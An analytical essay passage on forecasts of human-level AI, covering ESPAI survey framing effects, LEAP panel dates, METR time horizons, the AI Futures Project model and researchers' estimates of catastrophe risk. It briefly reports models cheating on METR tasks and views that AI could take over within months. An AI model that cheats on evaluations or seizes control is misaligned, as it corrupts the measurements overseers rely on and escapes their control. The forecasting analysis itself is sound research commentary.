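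The gap is only ten years at the 10% level (2027 and 2037), but it is much larger at the 50% level because opinion on FAOL is split. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that individual respondents gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large group close to 0% and another close to 100%. The average of two such groups stays near 50% for a long time, so a small change in the size of either group can move the 50% date by decades. Using the original method, Adamczewski calculated that the FAOL curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

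A third way of asking gave an answer close to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same speed, the median projection would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. This estimate is rough, since we can't infer from progress in one area, such as speech recognition, when machines will be able to do everything, but it makes 2116 look more like an outlier.

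None of these dates refers to superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Many of these researchers therefore expect a long interval between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The second framing effect appears even when the milestone is the same. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years had a combined median of 17 years until HLMI, or about 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities had a median of 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. Since respondents were randomly assigned to a version, the difference must come from the wording or the format.

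The effect of question wording is clearest in the raw answers. The median respondent said 20 years when asked how long it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, but gave a 30% chance when asked how likely it was to exist within 20 years.

Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022 but did not explain it. The question format may influence the answers. Asking for the year in which the probability reaches 90% seems to imply that it will eventually get there. Asking for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years makes it easy to give small numbers, and respondents who want to sound cautious can do so for all three. These possible effects don't show which format brings out what people really believe.

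Framing effects can't easily explain the shift between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of formats both times. Even the longer of the two 2023 medians, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 median of 37 years. Framing effects therefore cast much more doubt on any particular date than on the finding that researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner.

Individual answers also vary widely within a single question format. Among people who named a time for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away (2030 to 2073). For FAOL, they ranged from 20 to 200 years away. The narrow band around the combined curve in AI Impacts' charts shows only the uncertainty about the average, which is small because the sample is large. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole chart.

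Adamczewski concedes that "disagreement" may not be the right word for this. If people's answers change this much with the wording, expert opinion on the question could also be called unstable or undefined. Grace defends the survey by arguing that decisions about AI policy depend on guesses about the future anyway, and she would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't make 2047 a more reliable estimate than 2040 or 2057.

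### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the published dates depended on AI Impacts' analysis choices, and made four changes.

First, he combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, treating them as two versions of one question and weighting them equally. Second, he took the median of the individual curves for each year instead of the average. Third, he replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. Finally, he showed the range of opinion by marking where the middle half of the individual forecasts lie.

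| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL (Adamczewski's calculation) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Combining the questions explains nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied his other changes to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates stayed close to the originals.

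Using the median mainly narrows the forecast. In the early years, most people give low probabilities, but a few give high ones that pull the average up. Later, most people are nearly certain, but a minority remain near zero and pull the average down. The median is unaffected by how extreme these minorities are, so its curve starts lower and ends higher. This is why Adamczewski's 80% date, 2103, comes slightly before the original one for HLMI alone, even though he added the much later FAOL answers. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years.

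The choice of curve made little difference overall, although some of the gamma curves fitted badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98%. Errors like this largely cancel out across thousands of answers.

Whether to combine the questions is harder to decide. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, people's answers to both are evidence about a single date, and there is no good reason to discard half of it. But if respondents understood them as different events, 2073 combines answers to different questions and doesn't describe what anybody expects. Adamczewski argues, partly on practical grounds, that readers will remember one number whatever AI Impacts does, and that so far they have tended to choose the earlier one. He checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave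 only HLMI and one gave both.

By quoting selectively from the same survey, a writer can cite 2047 to argue that AI researchers expect human-level AI soon, or 2116 to argue that they have long timelines. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one date, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also recommends reporting how much the respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

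### LEAP and the date of 2050

ESPAI's published answers are now three years old. The most recent large source of experts' predicted dates is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. LEAP surveys experts and the public every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It surveys the same people each time, so it is easier to tell whether they are changing their minds than with ESPAI, which draws a new sample for every round.

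At its launch, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the experts are therefore not AI researchers in ESPAI's sense. This may matter less than expected, because the institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the four professional groups in the first three waves.

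In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel gave dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead requires AGI to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so there is some doubt about what the respondents had in mind.

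The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year of arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so reporting it as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20% chance that it does not. The overall probability for each year is the conditional probability multiplied by 80%.

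| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 80% of the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That conditional chance is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057 or 2058.

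This is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, like the superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises. Suppose three experts give chances of 60%, 80% and 100% that AGI arrives before 2100, and chances of 50%, 90% and 20% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 30%. The approximation works better if the people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century also expect it late, which seems likely. Finding the exact figure requires multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

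LEAP's unconditional date is the one to compare with ESPAI's, since ESPAI counts people who answered "never". LEAP's experts in 2026 gave a later date for AGI than ESPAI's researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though LEAP's AGI is in most respects easier to achieve. It doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a person. This doesn't prove that experts have become more sceptical, because the two surveys asked different people in different ways. LEAP's AGI must be a product that customers can buy, while ESPAI's HLMI only has to be feasible to build. ESPAI's combined date also includes answers from the fixed-probabilities format, which produces earlier dates.

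LEAP's own panellists have moved the other way. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This suggests they would have given later dates for AGI a year earlier, but LEAP had not asked them then.

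### Forecasting what a panel will agree

LEAP's question is also unusual because, strictly, it asks for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute uses a vote to settle the matter because people argue about whether a system counts as AGI even when they have a definition.

It also means that respondents are forecasting other people's judgement as well as the technology. An expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2045, but that most colleagues will take five years to admit it, should answer 2050. An expert who expects an impressive product to convince the panel too soon should give a date earlier than they expect AGI itself. The medians don't show how many respondents thought about this. Since LEAP is due to run only until 2028, they also had to imagine a future panel.

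An early LEAP question shows how easily such answers can be misread. The first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's estimate for the rapid scenario was 23% of the panel. In November 2025 the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

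Critics pointed out two mistakes in the institute's report. It treated choosing the scenario that best matches reality as judging that everything in that scenario has happened, and it treated respondents' estimates of a share of votes as probabilities. An expert who was almost certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Another might think there was an even chance of rapid progress but expect the panel to be divided whatever happened. The institute corrected its report, which now gives the result as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

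The Wave 8 question avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability of agreement about AGI, not of AGI itself.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. In the 2025 methodology FAQ, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by December 2026. The latest published answers from that survey are therefore still those from 2023, which predate most of the progress described at the start of this account. LEAP has moved on to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers LEAP's ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026 and dealt with harm from AI.

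Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could hold that view with a median estimate for human-level AI of either 2030 or 2060, so the result doesn't measure their timelines.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that in October, 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. These forecasts are about particular abilities, not AGI, and people who choose to work at an AI company may have been more optimistic about the technology to begin with. But the results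 suggest that a survey with few respondents from industry, such as the 2023 ESPAI, could miss a group with much shorter timelines.

The age of the surveys is another reason to be cautious about mid-century dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts and superforecasters had mostly underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. LEAP's panellists gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, before the evidence of faster AI research that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward in November. Some panellists may have done the same since, but no later survey wave includes AGI dates.

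## Forecasts from trends and models, and how past forecasts have fared

Forecasters can rely less on opinion by measuring something that has been growing steadily, deciding what level of it would amount to AGI, and estimating when the trend will reach that level. They still need judgement, mostly to choose the level. The best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 used computing power. The most closely watched ones now use the length of the tasks AI can do, or how much AI speeds up the work of the people who build it.

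### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released the draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* in 2020. Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody had trained one, so Cotra used comparisons with biology to gauge the amount.

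A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 32, so growing into a skilled adult takes something like 10²⁴ operations. The nervous systems of all our ancestors performed around 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. Cotra gave little weight to either extreme and most to estimates in between, for training a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain that needs as much data as existing networks would at that size.

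The other half of the calculation is how much computation a developer can afford. Cotra projected the price of hardware, the efficiency of algorithms and companies' willingness to spend to find the year when a developer could afford the required amount. Suppose training needs a million times more computation than anyone can afford today. The gap would close in 24 years if it shrank tenfold every four years, or in 12 if it shrank tenfold every two. After spreading the probability over all the anchors, Cotra arrived at a median of about 2050, and in 2022 brought it forward to about 2040.

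The weakest part of the method is its estimate of how much computation is required. In the middle estimates, this depends on how long a system must act before it gets feedback. Training on tasks with feedback after a year takes far more computation than training on tasks with feedback after a second. A year is about 30 million seconds, so this one choice can change the requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that once developers can afford enough computation, they will know how to use it.

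### METR's time horizon

METR directly measures what AI can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

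A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the AI's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

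*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In May 2026, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

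A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long as 3.1 hours, so reaching it takes 5.75 doublings. By simple extrapolation, that would take 23 months at four months per doubling (until April 2028), or 40 months at seven months per doubling (until September 2029).

| Task length at 80% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
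| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

Getting a date for AGI from this table requires deciding which row counts as AGI, and nobody has a good way to decide. An AI that could finish a year-long programming project might still be unable to run a school or repair a boiler.

The starting point of 3 hours 6 minutes is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move every date in the table by roughly five to eight months, much less than choosing a different row would.

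Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length. Tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the whole trend since 2019 includes that easier growth.

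METR is also running out of long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not settle on a figure in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it treated cheating. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

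### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, models what happens when AI speeds up its own development. In its model, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good experiments, after which progress accelerates sharply. The first milestone is the "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

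The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when that would happen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this method has "huge weaknesses". They do not know what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will double more quickly as models improve, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. In August they therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies.

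Their simplest uplift calculation needs three numbers. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Programmers without AI have an uplift of 1, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the calculation gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

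The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

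In August, the three authors' overall medians for the automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 before AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it to mid-2028. But Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after October 2070.

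In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of this speedup by November below 4%.

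They tried several ways of turning the new figure into a date for the superhuman AI researcher, the milestone in their November forecast. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research taste, with no further speed-up, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and its employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The median date in those futures was February 2027, and it was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Overall, they gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

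Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The surprise is a reason to shorten the model's forecast but also to trust the model less, since Lifland and colleagues explored why it had been wrong and reached no strong conclusions.

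Cotra now expects much faster progress than she did in 2020. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Mowshowitz reports similar shifts in other people's views. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. METR (2026) was more cautious about Claude Mythos 5.2, which it tested in September, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

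### The case for later dates

People who expect later dates mostly accept that AI has become very good at programming and mathematics, but they doubt that the methods behind this will work as well elsewhere. Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. A computer can automatically run a program's tests or check a formal proof, but not evaluate a new research direction, which may take years to prove good or bad.

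METR's latest tests support part of this argument. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the time horizon work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI continued to improve exponentially on some of them. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

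Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That implies an internal figure of about twelve minutes.

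The 26.7 hours may be too high, because reaching it from 3.1 hours in May would take three doublings in less than four months. But if the horizon had doubled only once by September, to about six hours, it would still have been thirty times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. Naam acknowledges other objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies look only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Both sources estimate shorter horizons on internal tasks, but their estimates of the gap differ by a factor of more than ten.

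METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, whereas most employees rely on years of conversations and familiarity with their work. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

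The difficulty of automating physical work is a separate reason for later dates. Roboticists have known for decades that some tasks people consider hard, such as chess, are easier to automate than things a small child can do, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. A robot also learns in real time, and its mistakes can break things. Tadepalli's point about the time it takes to collect data from other fields applies here too. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon can reply that the automated researchers will find better ways to train robots and will need less data, but nobody has tested this.

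In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it, and changing firms and institutions to use those products. They expect the last step to take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. This is a good argument for expecting later economic effects, but it has no direct bearing on the date of HLMI, which depends on feasibility, not adoption.

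### How past forecasts have fared

The clearest miss in the expert surveys is in mathematics. In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once a well-funded top laboratory could get AI to do it in under a year, even if the laboratory chose not to. Respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Another task was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Respondents put the 50% date for that task after 2047.

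On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. AI reached the milestone more than twenty years before the survey's 50% date, and it was feasible even earlier by the survey's definition, which only required a laboratory to be within a year of doing it. A 50% date allows for early success, so this one result can't show that the probabilities were wrong. But the other evidence on mathematics and software also suggests that progress has been faster than forecast.

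In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about a set of 15 hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, soon after the survey closed. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

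LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon has fared little better. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. If the horizon doubles every seven months from there, it will reach almost 7 hours by the end of December, and if it doubles every four months, it will reach about 12. Developers have also released stronger models since, so the experts' figure is very likely too low.

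The median forecast date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The simple extrapolation reaches that length between October 2026 and February 2027. Even people who follow the measure closely have underestimated its growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast early in 2026 that the best 50% horizon would grow from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. About a month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached roughly 12 hours.

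People who expected fast progress have sometimes overestimated it. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments that AI might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They revised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. By November, they and their co-authors considered the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

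Kokotajlo also has a good early record. In 2021 he forecast AI's development year by year up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called the forecast a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The post's writer helped produce AI 2027 and is not a neutral judge.

The longest record, from the AI Impacts surveys, is mixed. For 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. Part of this shift comes from the survey method, so it does not by itself show that researchers in 2016 were too optimistic. Grace and colleagues repeated every task, including any that AI could already do, and their fitted curves start at 0% on the day of the survey. A task that AI could do by 2020 would therefore still get a date after 2023. For example, researchers in 2016 expected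 AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023, yet the 2023 survey still produced a future date.

That explanation doesn't work for occupations that AI hasn't yet taken over. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople all moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. In 2016, respondents expected AI to be able to drive trucks by 2027. Driverless trucks now run on some routes, but machines can't yet do all of a driver's job, and they are further from doing a surgeon's. In 2023, respondents also placed installing the wiring in a new house among the tasks furthest from being automated.

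Success in mathematics and software is therefore weak evidence about the date for all human work. An AI system can safely make millions of attempts at a proof and let a computer discard the failures, at little cost, but no one can practise surgery on patients that way. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are already about twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, although it had expected a factor of only about four. Because HLMI requires machines to do every task, its date depends on the last task they learn to do. Forecasters who were twenty years too late on Navier–Stokes have good reason to bring forward their dates for other work that a computer can check. How far they should move their dates for surgeons and electricians depends mostly on whether automated research can speed up robotics, and the record contains no test of that yet.

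## What surveys say about the chance of catastrophe

The AI researchers who gave ESPAI their dates for human-level AI also estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the 2023 round, the median answer was 5% for three of the four questions about catastrophe and 10% for the fourth, while the mean answers ranged from 9% to 19%. None of the four questions was about extinction alone, but according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all gave some version of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

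### ESPAI's four questions

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two of the four questions. For the first, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Müller and Bostrom had used almost the same format. At the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of the other three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These three do not mention HLMI.

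| Outcome | Condition | Horizon | Answers | Median | Mean | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | HLMI exists at some point | "The long run" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | None | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
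| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | None | 2123 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the last three shares as people who answered "greater than 10%". That can't be right for loss of control, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too.)

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace explains that the team mentioned disempowerment to cover every outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. This makes the category close to existential catastrophe in the usual sense. But Grace acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents named other disasters in their written comments. A headline about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates what the respondents said.

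Most respondents were both hopeful and worried. On the question about HLMI, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

The mean was 16.2% without a time limit and 14.4% with a 100-year limit, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Respondents apparently expected most of the danger to come before 2123, which is consistent with their combined date of 2047 for HLMI.

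### Why the means are higher than the medians

As with ESPAI's dates, a few extreme answers can move the mean without affecting the median. Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, which almost exactly match ESPAI's figures for future AI advances. Without the last researcher, the mean would fall to 9.2% but the median would still be 5%. Answers about a small risk are often skewed this way, because someone who thinks the risk is negligible can go only a few points below the typical answer, while someone who is very worried can go ninety points above it.

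The real answers also varied widely. The middle half of the answers about future AI advances spanned 19 percentage points. No answer can be below zero, so at least a quarter of respondents put the risk at 19% or more. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of those asked about loss of control put it at 29% or more.

The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. Someone who has to make a decision and has no idea which researchers are right has more reason to use the mean, which gives every researcher's view equal weight. ESPAI's date of 2047 already comes from an average of this kind, so quoting it alongside a 5% risk combines an average with a median. Averaging the risk estimates too would give 9% or 16%, depending on the question.

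### Answers that do not fit together

In 2023, respondents gave extinction through loss of control of AI a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% and a median of 10% against 5%. The general category includes loss of control as well as other causes such as deliberate misuse, so it can't be the less likely of the two. The same thing happened in 2022, when the means were 20.5% and 15.7%. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The 2023 gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

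The medians make the difference look bigger than it is. People tend to give round numbers, and when many answer 5% or 10%, a small shift can move the median from one to the other. The share who answered 10% or more was 47% for AI advances in general and 51% for loss of control, and that four-point difference was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

The smaller difference that remains could be due to the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a specific story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Extinction after humans lose control of their machines is easier to picture than extinction from "future AI advances". The wording may also have misled some respondents. Respondents were asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction, and some may have taken the inability for granted. They would then have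 estimated the chance of extinction if nobody can control AI, which should be higher. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The mean was strangely low, at 9%, for the question that asked respondents to assume HLMI will arrive, even though its worst category is, if anything, broader than extinction and disempowerment. The question about AI advances made no such assumption, and its mean was 16.2%. Both averages can be right only if AI is more dangerous in futures where HLMI never arrives than in futures where it does. If there is a 90% chance that HLMI eventually exists, it would account for 8.1 of the 16.2 points, and weaker AI would have to destroy or disempower humanity in 81% of the remaining futures, which hardly anybody believes.

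Asking different people can't explain the mismatch either, because Grace and colleagues chose the 1,321 respondents at random from the group that had just averaged 9%. Many of them must have given two answers that don't fit together. The most likely reason is the format of the questions. When people have to divide 100% among five outcomes, every point they give to a good outcome leaves less for the bad ones. In the later questions, they give only one probability, and the alternatives aren't stated. Respondents had also read several questions about what might go wrong with AI by then.

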